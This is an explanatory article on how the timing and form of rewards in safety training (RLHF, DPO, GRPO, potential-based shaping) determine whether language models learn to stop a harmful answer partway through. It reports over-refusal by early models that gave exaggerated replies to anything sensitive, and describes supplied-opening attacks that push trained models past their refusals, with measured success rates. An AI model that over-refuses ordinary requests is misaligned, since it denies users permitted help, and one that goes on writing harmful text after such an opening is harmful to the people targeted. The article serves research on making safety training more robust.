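# How reward timing shapes when language models abandon a harmful answer partway through

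## One score for a whole answer, and many points at which to stop

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The familiar refusal opens with an apology, but a model can also begin a harmful answer and then abandon it. It may stop after a sentence, write half the instructions before declining to continue, or, in some systems, delete what it has written. Whether it learns to do this depends in large part on its reward, the number that training pushes it to increase. Most training assigns a single reward to the finished answer, after the model has passed every point at which it could have stopped.

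In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and rewards make it more likely to repeat the ones that went well. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) sets out the usual way to apply this to text. The state is the request plus everything written so far, and each action appends one token. The model's policy, written π, gives a probability to each possible next token in each state. Picking the end-of-text token ends the answer, and in the formal version used in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), no further reward can follow. A model halfway through a harmful answer can therefore abandon it at any token, either by picking the end-of-text token or, more often, by starting a sentence of refusal that leads there a little later.

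Take an invented request for a phone script that will talk a pensioner out of her bank password. Suppose the full answer has five segments:

1. an agreeable opening ("Sure, here is a script");
2. general background on phone fraud, of the kind banks print in their own warnings;
3. the words of the call;
4. replies for when the victim grows suspicious;
5. closing tips that mostly repeat what came before.

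The harm is in segments 3 and 4. The model can stop after any segment, and it can also refuse before writing the first.

If the model refuses at the start, the user gets only a refusal. If it stops mid-answer, the user keeps whatever it has already written. After segment 2 that is a leaflet's worth of background, and after segment 4 it is a working script followed by an apology. The model can also withdraw an answer by emitting a signal that deletes text it has already written, so the final record may hold only a refusal. But the user may already have read some of the deleted text, because many chat services display text as the model produces it. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, described the Chinese company's app displaying information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleting it and putting a stock apology in its place. A withdrawal after segment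 4 keeps the script from the user only if the service holds the text back until the answer is complete.

Software outside the model can also cut an answer short. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, separate classifiers watch the text as Claude models write it and can end the answer midway, whereas a refusal the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. DeepSeek's deletions probably came from outside the model too, since Meyer found the censorship far less consistent in smaller versions running on a user's own computer. The reward in training affects only the stops the model itself produces.

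### How one score reaches every token

A sequence-level reward is one score for a whole answer, given after the answer is finished. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version from Anthropic. People compared pairs of responses, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the assistant was trained to increase that model's score, which came at the end of each response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version, used in OpenAI's GPT-5. Its reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1 and both based on the final response. A phone script containing segments 3 and 4 would get a safety score near 0, so its reward would be near 0 with or without an apology at the end.

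Trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π₀. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a request x it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], over answers y that π writes.

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that were improbable under π₀. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β penalises drift more strongly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty applies token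 by token even when the reward arrives only at the end. If π₀ almost never breaks off midway, the penalty discourages the trained model from learning to do so.

How high a price trainers set varies a lot. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected they could have done without it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, used 0.04, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) dropped the penalty altogether to encourage exploration. (The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the reward scales differ.)

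Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced to avoid training a separate reward model. It learns from preference pairs: two answers to one request, one of them marked as better. Call the better answer y⁺ and the worse one y⁻. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a judge prefers y⁺ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The KL-penalised objective has a known best policy, and running that solution backwards gives the reward as β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the request. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves a loss in terms of the model alone:

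L = −average of log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Lowering L makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻, with the largest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The label covers the whole answer, but each log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows that one can read DPO as learning a reward for every token. If a script that breaks off after segment 2 is paired with one that runs to the end, and their first two segments match word for word, the terms for the shared tokens cancel and the loss compares only the refusal with segments 3 to 5. If a refusal at the start is paired with the full script, the comparison begins at the first token.

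Policy-gradient methods need no ready-made pairs. The model writes answers of its own, and training then changes the probability of what it wrote, in the direction

∇J = average of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Here aₜ is the token the model picked in state sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change to the model's parameters that makes that token more likely. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the result was than expected. Training makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

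Some methods train a second network to estimate the expected score at every token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, a scorer rates each one, and every token of answer i gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the group has four answers to the phone-script request. One refuses at the start, one stops after segment 2, one writes four segments and then apologises, and one runs to the end. A judge that marks answers only as harmless or harmful gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the answer with the late apology, the agreeable opening, the background, the script and the apology all receive −1, although a trainer would want to keep only the apology.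 If all four answers had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the request.

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each answer, so even when two tokens have the same advantage, one in a ten-word refusal counts for more than one in a long script. A later variant called DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group instead, which removes that difference.

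The credit assignment problem is working out how much each token contributed to the score of a whole answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on the problem and calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. There is some direct evidence that this approximation is a poor match for safety training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a small model with a teacher that had safety instructions, across 500 harmful answers, and found that the two disagreed mostly at particular positions and on words that open a compliant reply. This fits with shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

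Still, equal credit within one sampled answer can have unequal effects over thousands of them. The background in segment 2 appears in both high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so the updates that make it more and less likely partly cancel. Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, but they also note that the final score is an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of how good each token choice was.

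One response to the noise is to score smaller pieces of the output. A process reward scores a step or segment, and a token-level reward scores each token. In the best-known comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to pick one solution to a mathematics problem out of 500. The model trained on step-by-step labels chose better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. But the experiment tested only the choice among finished solutions, and steps in a calculation are easier to mark right or wrong than sentences in a conversation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that process rewards are harder to collect and easier to exploit when the trainer specifies them badly.

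GRPO also has a process version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. If the only rewards in the answer with the late apology are −1 at the end of segment 3 and −1 at the end of segment 4, then, before normalisation, the tokens of segments 1 to 3 get −2, those of segment 4 get −1, and the apology gets 0. The apology is therefore not penalised for the harm before it. The opening is still penalised, which may be fair, since the harmful segments followed from it.

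### Two meanings of timing

The "timing" of a reward can mean either when in the sequence the trainer gives it or whether the amount depends on when the model stopped. A trainer can change one without changing the other.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, change only the timing of the reward. Their method divides a response's single score among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares add up to the original score, so a script with a late apology receives the same total as before. If later reward counts in full, as it usually does in training language models, the ranking of answers by total reward stays the same. Potential-based shaping, an older method for giving reward early, also leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions. Chen and colleagues warn that finer splits aren't always better, because when people have judged only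 whole responses, dividing the score among tokens can amplify its noise.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) presents the opposite case, using models that write out their reasoning before answering. A judge finds the first sentence of the reasoning where the model recognises the harm and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. If k of the N sentences come before it, one component of the reward is 1 − k/N. In a five-sentence trace, recognition in the first sentence scores 1, recognition in the third scores 0.6, and no recognition scores 0. Padding the trace also raises the score, since recognition in the third sentence of ten scores 0.8. Although this component depends on how early the model recognises the harm, it goes into one score given at the end for the whole output, and every token gets the same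 advantage.

Zhou and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model with supplied openings, text that a tester places at the start of the model's output for the model to continue. When training rewarded only the safety of the final answer, the model's reasoning was safety-aware in 57.8% of cases. The full reward raised this to 75.1%, while the share of safe final answers fell from 99.4% to 97.4%. A single score per answer can evidently teach a model to notice harm in its reasoning. It's less clear that rewarding earlier recognition caused the gain, because a reward that is zero without recognition and positive with it would encourage recognition at any point.

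Comparing answers is another way to make the reward depend on the stopping point. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and argue that absolute scores often fail to distinguish an early refusal from a late abort. Their judge compares complete runs two at a time and is meant to favour the earlier refusal. The number of comparisons a run wins counts towards its GRPO reward. Such a judge would give the four phone-script answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and advantages calculated from the wins alone would be about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Stopping after segment 2 now does worse than refusing at once, and the late apology does better than the complete script, whereas the harmless-or-harmful judge left both pairs tied.

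Many segment-by-segment rewards change both when the reward arrives and whether the total depends on where the model stops. If an answer turns harmful at segment 3 and each harmful segment gets −1 as it ends, the penalties start before the whole answer is finished, and the total is 0 if the model stops after segment 2, −1 after segment 3, and −2 after segment 4. If a model trained this way stops sooner than one trained on a single harmless-or-harmful score, either change could be the cause, and only an experiment that varies one at a time can show which.

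Any reward that always prefers the earlier stop gives its highest score to refusing at the first token. That is the right answer for the phone script, but for a harmless request it is over-refusal, which a reward computed only on harmful requests cannot measure. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022, when many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. They reasoned that a flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score and easier to learn than being helpful. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed the problem. Zhou and colleagues use a separate reward for harmless requests, which falls the more the answer refuses.

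## Gradient theory: which tokens a whole-answer score can teach

In the group of four phone-script answers, the harmless-or-harmful judge gave the late apology the same advantage of −1 as the script before it. It might seem that training would then make such apologies rarer. On average it leaves them alone. Once the model has written the script, the judge gives 0 whether the model apologises or carries on, so training pushes down whichever next token the model happened to pick. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens must add up to one, and over many samples the pushes cancel. (The original GRPO formula tips the balance slightly towards carrying on, because each token of a longer answer carries less of the penalty.)

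*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) develops this cancellation into a general theory of where safety training can have an effect. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training Bai and colleagues used. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### Where the score becomes fixed

Young starts from a function, Harm(y), that scores a finished answer y. Partway through an answer the score isn't known yet, but it has an expected value:

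hₜ = average of Harm(y), over all the ways the model might finish an answer that begins with the tokens y₁ … yₜ.

Before the first token, h₀ is the model's average harm on the request. After the last token, hₜ is simply the score. Each token changes the expected harm by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and given the text so far these changes average zero, because hₜ₋₁ already takes account of everything the model might write next. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. It follows that changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, so the variance of the final score splits into one piece per token:

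Var(Harm) = I₁ + I₂ + … , where Iₜ = average of Δₜ².

Young calls Iₜ the harm information at position t. It is large where the choice of token usually affects the score a lot, and zero where no choice affects it.

A small invented tree of possible answers shows the arithmetic. Each answer has three tokens, each standing for a whole sentence. The model first agrees or refuses, with probability 0.5 each. If it agrees, it writes the phone script with probability 0.8 or a warning about fraud with probability 0.2. After the script, it carries on with probability 0.9 or stops and apologises with probability 0.1. The judge gives a harm score of 1 to any answer that contains the script and 0 to all others.

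The expected harm starts at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Agreeing raises it to 0.8 and refusing lowers it to 0, a change of 0.4 either way, so I₁ = 0.4² = 0.16. After an agreement, the script raises the expected harm to 1 and the warning lowers it to 0. The variance in expected harm from that choice is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the model reaches it only half the time, so I₂ = 0.08. The third token doesn't change the expected harm, so I₃ = 0. The three values add up to 0.24, the variance of a score that equals 1 in 40% of cases, so two thirds of the harm information is at the first token.

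Training follows the gradient of average harm with respect to the model's parameters. Young shows that this gradient is also a sum over positions, with the term at position t being

Gₜ = average, over the text the model writes before t, of Cov( hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | text so far) ).

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Training therefore changes a token's probability only to the extent that picking the token goes with higher or lower expected harm. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the model holds a number called a logit that sets the odds between them, and the push on the logit comes to

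(chance of reaching the choice) × p(1 − p) × (difference in expected harm between the two tokens).

In the tree, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 at the first token and 0.5 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.08 at the second. At the third token it is 0.4 × 0.09 × 0 = 0, because stopping and continuing have the same expected harm.

The harm horizon is the last position at which a token can still change the score. In the tree, this is the second position. By Young's zero-gradient theorem, Gₜ = 0 at every later position. More training doesn't help, because more samples only give a more accurate estimate of a gradient that is zero. Young concludes that shallow alignment results from the standard objective itself, and that standard objectives cannot produce anything deeper "regardless of optimization quality".

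The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the same result without gradients. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(−λ·Harm), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. λ is the weight on harm, or 1/β in the notation used for DPO. If λ is about 2.3, the factor for a harmful answer is 0.1, and the share of harmful answers in the tree falls from 40% to about 6%, which looks like successful safety training. But the factor is 0.1 whether the model stops after the script or continues, so the relative odds of the two stay the same, and a model that writes the script still stops only 10% of the time.

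This would explain why supplied openings work so well against trained models. If the opening already covers the harm horizon, the model continues from a region where the score gave no training signal. Young also shows that when λ is small and each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence between the trained and starting models at position t is at most on the order of λ²Iₜ. The divergence should therefore be concentrated at the positions that carry harm information, and measured divergence does fall off after the first few tokens.

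### The horizon depends on the scorer

The theorem takes the harm score as given. Its implication for reward timing is an inference: the harm horizon depends on the scorer, so a trainer can move it by scoring answers differently. If a judge treats every answer with a harmful start as equally bad, the horizon falls at that start, and nothing after it can teach the model to stop. If the judge gives some credit for stopping sooner, the horizon falls later.

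If the judge in the tree now gives a harm score of 0.4 instead of 1 to an answer that stops straight after the script, the third token starts to matter.

| | Stopping after the script scores 1 | Stopping after the script scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Push at the first token | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Push at the second token | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| Push at the third token | 0 | 0.022 |
| Chance of stopping after the script, under the best policy with λ ≈ 2.3 | 10% | 31% |

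The pairwise judge of Agarwal and colleagues gives a late apology one more win than the complete script, so its horizon comes late. The GPT-5 reward that Yuan and colleagues describe stays at 0 once the safety score has reached 0, whatever the model writes afterwards. Methods that only divide a fixed total reward among the tokens, such as S2T-RLHF, don't move the horizon, because the expected harm depends only on the total. They may still make learning less noisy.

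Even with a more discerning judge, the push at the third token is only about a ninth of the push at the first, partly because the model rarely stops there and partly because it reaches the script in only 40% of its answers. As training succeeds, the model writes the script less often and has fewer chances to learn to stop partway. Once it agrees to the request 1% of the time instead of 50%, the push at the third token is fifty times smaller. A model can learn to refuse at the first token long before it learns much about stopping later, even when the reward favours both.

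Unlike the scorer in the tree, real reward models usually give slightly different scores to two bad answers, and GRPO can magnify the difference. If a group contains only harmful answers and they score 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation turns those scores into advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Late tokens may therefore get a strong push after all. That push is useful if the best answer scored higher because it ended in an apology, but not if it scored higher only because of its punctuation. Young acknowledges that a learned scorer can have a horizon of its own and that its errors can produce spurious gradients. Young also acknowledges that the theory describes alignment to harm as the scorer measures it, which may differ from real harm.

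### Paying for recovery directly

Young's own remedy leaves the harm score alone and adds a second penalty for failing to recover. The full objective, which training minimises, is

λ · average Harm + μ · Σₜ γ^(t−1) · average of [1 − P(recovery token at t)] + Σₜ KLₜ.

The recovery tokens are a chosen set of words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". The average in the middle term is over harmful openings from a separate collection, Q, which the model doesn't have to write itself. The weight μ sets the strength of the penalty, and the discount γ, which is at most 1, reduces the penalty at later positions. Because the penalty depends directly on the next token, it has a gradient even where the harm score has stopped changing.

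Beyond the horizon the best policy has a simple form. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. If the starting model picks a recovery token with probability p₀, the trained model picks one with log-odds

log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + μγ^(t−1).

So the penalty adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of recovery. If p₀ = 0.001 (log-odds of about −6.9) and μ = 7, the penalty adds the full 7 at the first token and raises the probability of recovery to about 0.52. This figure leaves out the harm score, which also acts on the first token. If γ = 1, the probability is also 0.52 at every later token. A model with a 0.52 chance of recovering at each token would get through five tokens without recovering only about one time in forty.

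With γ = 0.95, the discount shrinks the addition from 7 to about 0.57 by token 50, and the probability of recovery there is about 0.002, barely above where it started. In this example, each doubling of μ extends the stretch where recovery has at least an even chance by only 13 to 14 tokens. An even chance at token 50 would require a μ of about 85, which would make refusal at the first token almost certain for any request in Q.

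Leaving out the discount (γ = 1) also has a drawback. Raising the probability of recovery from 0.001 to 0.52 then adds a KL divergence of about 2.9 at every position. Young proves that the total grows without limit as answers get longer, and suggests that deep alignment may somewhat reduce fluency or knowledge. The divergence is also larger where the starting model is very unlikely to recover. With p₀ at one in a million, an even chance of recovery requires adding 13.8 to the log-odds.

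These figures assume that the model writes each harmful opening as often as Q supplies it, but after safety training it usually writes them less often. Young corrects for this in an appendix. The KL penalty applies only to text the model writes, while the recovery penalty applies to the openings in Q, so the addition to the log-odds is multiplied by the opening's frequency in Q divided by its frequency in the model's own text. If Q supplies an opening a hundred times as often as the model writes it, the addition at token 50 is about 57 instead of 0.57, and recovery is practically certain. The correction makes a discounted penalty look much better than the simple calculation did. But it also assumes that training can set the next-token probabilities after each opening separately, and a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Young concedes that a model of finite size may not be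 able to represent recovery from every kind of harmful opening.

### Other explanations of shallow alignment

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the same pattern by how predictable text becomes. They call a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text is already going "autoregressive consistency". Formally, for any small ε, there is a position after which the starting model gives each next token of a training answer a probability above 1 − ε. For example, once a refusal begins "I cannot", the rest is easy to predict. When a model is already sure of a token, raising the token's probability further takes little change, so the gradient is small. Lyu and colleagues prove that late tokens contribute gradients of order √ε, both in DPO and in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They extend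 the result from one training step to many.

The assumption is much stronger than their data support. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, two Llama models gave the next token an average probability that rose after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a soft version of the assumption and rightly point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but it still weakens the conclusion a lot. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. The measured confidence would therefore only reduce the gradient by about half. Part of the result also comes from the proof's cap on the size of the training steps, which keeps the parameters from moving far in total.

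Lyu and colleagues also experimented on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After further training on ordinary refusals, the model continued harmfully about 75% of the time when given an opening with 25 tokens of harmful text, and about as often when the same amount of harmful text came partway through a refusal. Training the model to refuse after harmful openings lowered the first rate to 4% but the second only to 18%. Training it on harmful passages placed inside refusals lowered the rates to 6.5% and 2.7%, respectively. The model could therefore learn to recover late in an answer when its training included late recoveries. Young's theory also predicts this, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

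In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a token's position itself causes incomplete learning, in which late positions keep the starting model's preferences. Early tokens, they say, receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, whereas a late token affects only its own. The argument about chains is doubtful for transformers, the networks behind these models, because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position, but they support the argument mainly with KL divergences and counts of "base-favored tokens", which the starting model rates as more probable than the safety-trained model does.

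Those counts are hard to interpret. Token probabilities add up to one, so wherever training changes them, some tokens become less probable, and those tokens are base-favored by definition. Bach and colleagues found more of them at the start of an answer (45 in harmful contexts) than from position 15 onwards (35). They attribute the early ones to competition between the two models and the late ones to weak training, an account that could fit almost any pattern. The comparison also used a Llama 3.1 starting model and a Llama 3 trained one, so some differences may come from the version. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), reports that base-favored tokens became more frequent after the training that was meant to complete the learning.

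The remedy, penalising base-favored tokens during training, reduced the success rate of supplied openings from 90% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 86% to 44% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These reductions don't prove that the diagnosis is right, because the penalty could work for another reason.

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how deep into an answer a refusal should come. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is the text so far, and the safety depth is the position of a refusal state. Their main theorem gives a number of training steps that is enough to bring the model's probability of leaving a refusal state below any chosen δ. Their γ makes each successive training step smaller. It is unrelated to token position and shares only its symbol with Young's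 γ.

The theorem covers staying in a refusal, but a model halfway through a phone script must first enter one. In Kao and colleagues' two-state example, training drives the chance of leaving the refusal state from 0.3 towards 0, while the chance of moving from ordinary text into a refusal stays at 0.2. The theorem also assumes a training signal that favours refusal at the chosen depth, whereas Young set out to explain why that signal is absent. In the same two-state example, the update formula would raise a probability from 0.7 to above 1.4, which is impossible, so Kao and colleagues add a normalisation step in their simulations.

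Their suggestion that several models together can make up for shallow alignment in each doesn't depend on any account of gradients. The published version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports that six models scored better on safety when trained on data that rotates the position of the refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* offers a different explanation. It finds that alignment is concentrated in the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn, and uses this to build a defence that runs while the model is writing. On that view, a model in the middle of a harmful answer may already be able to refuse but lack the cue to do so.

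The accounts of Young, Lyu and Bach are compatible because they concern different factors in the same product. The push on a two-way choice is the chance of reaching it, times p(1 − p), times the difference in expected harm. Young's theorem covers the case where the last factor is zero, and Lyu's argument covers the case where p(1 − p) is close to zero. Bach's account would add a fourth factor, how strongly the parameters affect the logit at that position. Any of these could make late learning weak, and because the factors multiply, several could contribute at once. A better judge may therefore not be enough to strengthen late learning. If the model stops mid-answer once in a thousand chances, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, and the push stays tiny even if the judge gives a lot of credit for stopping.

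One could test these theories by measuring the gradient at every position in answers where the harm comes late, such as a page of harmless history about telephone fraud that ends in a working script. If Young is right, the gradient should peak where the model turns from the history to the script. If Bach and colleagues are right, it should be strongest at the start and fade, and if Lyu and colleagues are right, it should be strong wherever the next word is hard to predict. A second test could use the same answers but replace the harmless-or-harmful judge with one that gives more credit for stopping earlier. Only Young's theory predicts that this change would produce gradients late in the answer. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

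### Problems with the argument

The zero-gradient theorem concerns the gradient contributed by a given position, but a model uses the same parameters at every position, so training at the first token also changes what the model does at the fiftieth. Young writes in an appendix that the trained model can therefore differ from the starting model beyond the horizon, but that the difference is uncorrelated with expected harm. Young infers that the model won't become more likely to recover there, and proposes checking this by measuring the KL divergence and the probability of recovery at each position.

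The inference is weaker than it sounds, because expected harm is constant beyond the horizon and nothing can correlate with a constant. A model that always recovered would pass the test just as well as one that never did. Young cites research showing that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. If training strengthens that direction to produce refusals at the first token, it might well produce some later refusals as a side effect. The theorem therefore shows that a flat score doesn't directly train late recovery, but it doesn't rule out late recovery appearing anyway.

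Some evidence suggests that late behaviour does change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for a method called Staged-Competence. In natural logarithms, even the baseline made the typical unsafe token about 27 times less probable than in the unaligned model, and Staged-Competence made it about 8,000 times less probable. This isn't decisive against Young, since the lost probability could have gone to other harmful wordings instead of refusals. But the models also resisted supplied openings better, which suggests that at least some of it went to safer text.

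DPO may be an exception for a different reason. The theorem averages over answers that the model writes itself, and the cancellation depends on including the alternatives at each point. DPO instead uses a fixed set of pairs, which usually contains only the harmful continuation at a late position in the worse answer. DPO lowers that continuation's probability, and nothing cancels the change. Young counts DPO among the methods the theory covers, and with unlimited pairs that included every continuation, DPO would reach the same best policy. With a few thousand pairs, it can probably change late tokens, though nothing in the loss determines which tokens become more likely.

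*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision early but aims to improve it. Its model writes a short assessment of the request and commits to a decision before replying. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. This is close to what we would expect from the harm horizon, with the outcome fixed at an identifiable early point. But they also found that training had made the reply itself more resistant to harm, so the effect wasn't confined to the decision.

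The recovery penalty identifies recovery by a single token, which can be ambiguous. "Sorry" can open a refusal, but it can also open "Sorry for the delay, here is the next part", and a model can abandon an answer with "However" or "I should stop here". A penalty based on a short list of tokens would miss those stops and reward some sentences that aren't stops. Autoregressive consistency probably helps, because a model that has written "Sorry, I can't" will usually go on to refuse. Lyu and colleagues use a similar shortcut in their main experiment. They count an answer as safe if a refusal phrase appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens, even if harmful text follows it.

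Finally, Young warns that refusing mid-answer can be worse than finishing the answer and providing context. For example, a reply about a dangerous medicine might list the amounts people misuse, then describe the signs of poisoning and when to call an ambulance. Stopping after the list would leave the reader with the more dangerous half. A good judge would score the finished reply as less harmful than the broken-off one, so the harm horizon would fall late, and even a single score for the whole answer could teach the model to continue. The recovery penalty would instead encourage the model to stop, since it rewards a refusal at every position regardless of what the rest of the answer would have contained. Within the horizon, Young's formula adds the two effects, and the ratio of λ to μ determines which is stronger.

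## Shaping theory: when paying a reward earlier changes where the model stops

Young's recovery penalty adds a new term to the objective. A more modest change is to keep the existing score but give it earlier, so that the penalty for the phone script comes at segment 3 instead of after segment 5. In reinforcement learning, extra rewards along the way are called reward shaping. An old theory covers when they change which behaviour is best and when they only make the best behaviour easier to learn.

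Extra rewards can backfire. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simplified example. Every step subtracts 1, a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this.

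### The theorem and its proof

The cure is an example of potential-based shaping. The trainer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here γ is the usual reinforcement learning discount, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition never changes which policies are best. They also proved that an extra reward of any other form will make the wrong behaviour best in some task, so it is safe only if the trainer knows more about the task.

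The main step of the proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Suppose an answer has T tokens and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the request, so it is the same for every answer. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the total reward of every answer by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

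Starting the same sum at any token t gives −Φ(sₜ) for every possible continuation, so the guarantee also covers a model that has already begun a harmful answer or must continue from a supplied opening. Klassen points out that the shift is the same for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. When γ = 1, the result also holds with a KL penalty, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a request doesn't change the best policy under the penalty.

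### Why a finished answer needs a potential of zero

Shaping can favor a worse ending if the potential at the end of an episode is not zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the totals are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to skip the shaping reward on the last step, but that moves the problem back one step, because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. For a language model, that includes answers cut off at a maximum length.

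A wrong end potential would do no harm in a task that always ends in the same state. But a language model controls when its answer ends and what it contains, so its answers end in many different states.

In the phone script example, assume a strict judge counts all five segments as harmful, even the agreeable opening, and gives −1 to any answer that contains at least one of them. A trainer who wants earlier stops adds shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of −k/5 for an unfinished answer with k harmful segments. The model then loses 0.2 as it completes each segment. If the end potential is zero, ending the answer adds back k/5. The total is therefore −1 whether the model stops after segment 1 (−0.2 + 0.2 − 1) or writes all five (−1 + 1 − 1).

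| Harmful segments before the stop | Flat score of −1 | Flat score, shaping, end potential 0 | Flat score, shaping, end potential −k/5 | Graded score of −k/5, with or without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (refuses at once) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

With the end potential at zero, the reward still doesn't favor stopping after segment 1 over stopping after segment 5. A graded score of −k/5 does, and shaping doesn't change that preference. Invariant shaping can therefore speed up the learning of a preference already in the reward, but it can't create one.

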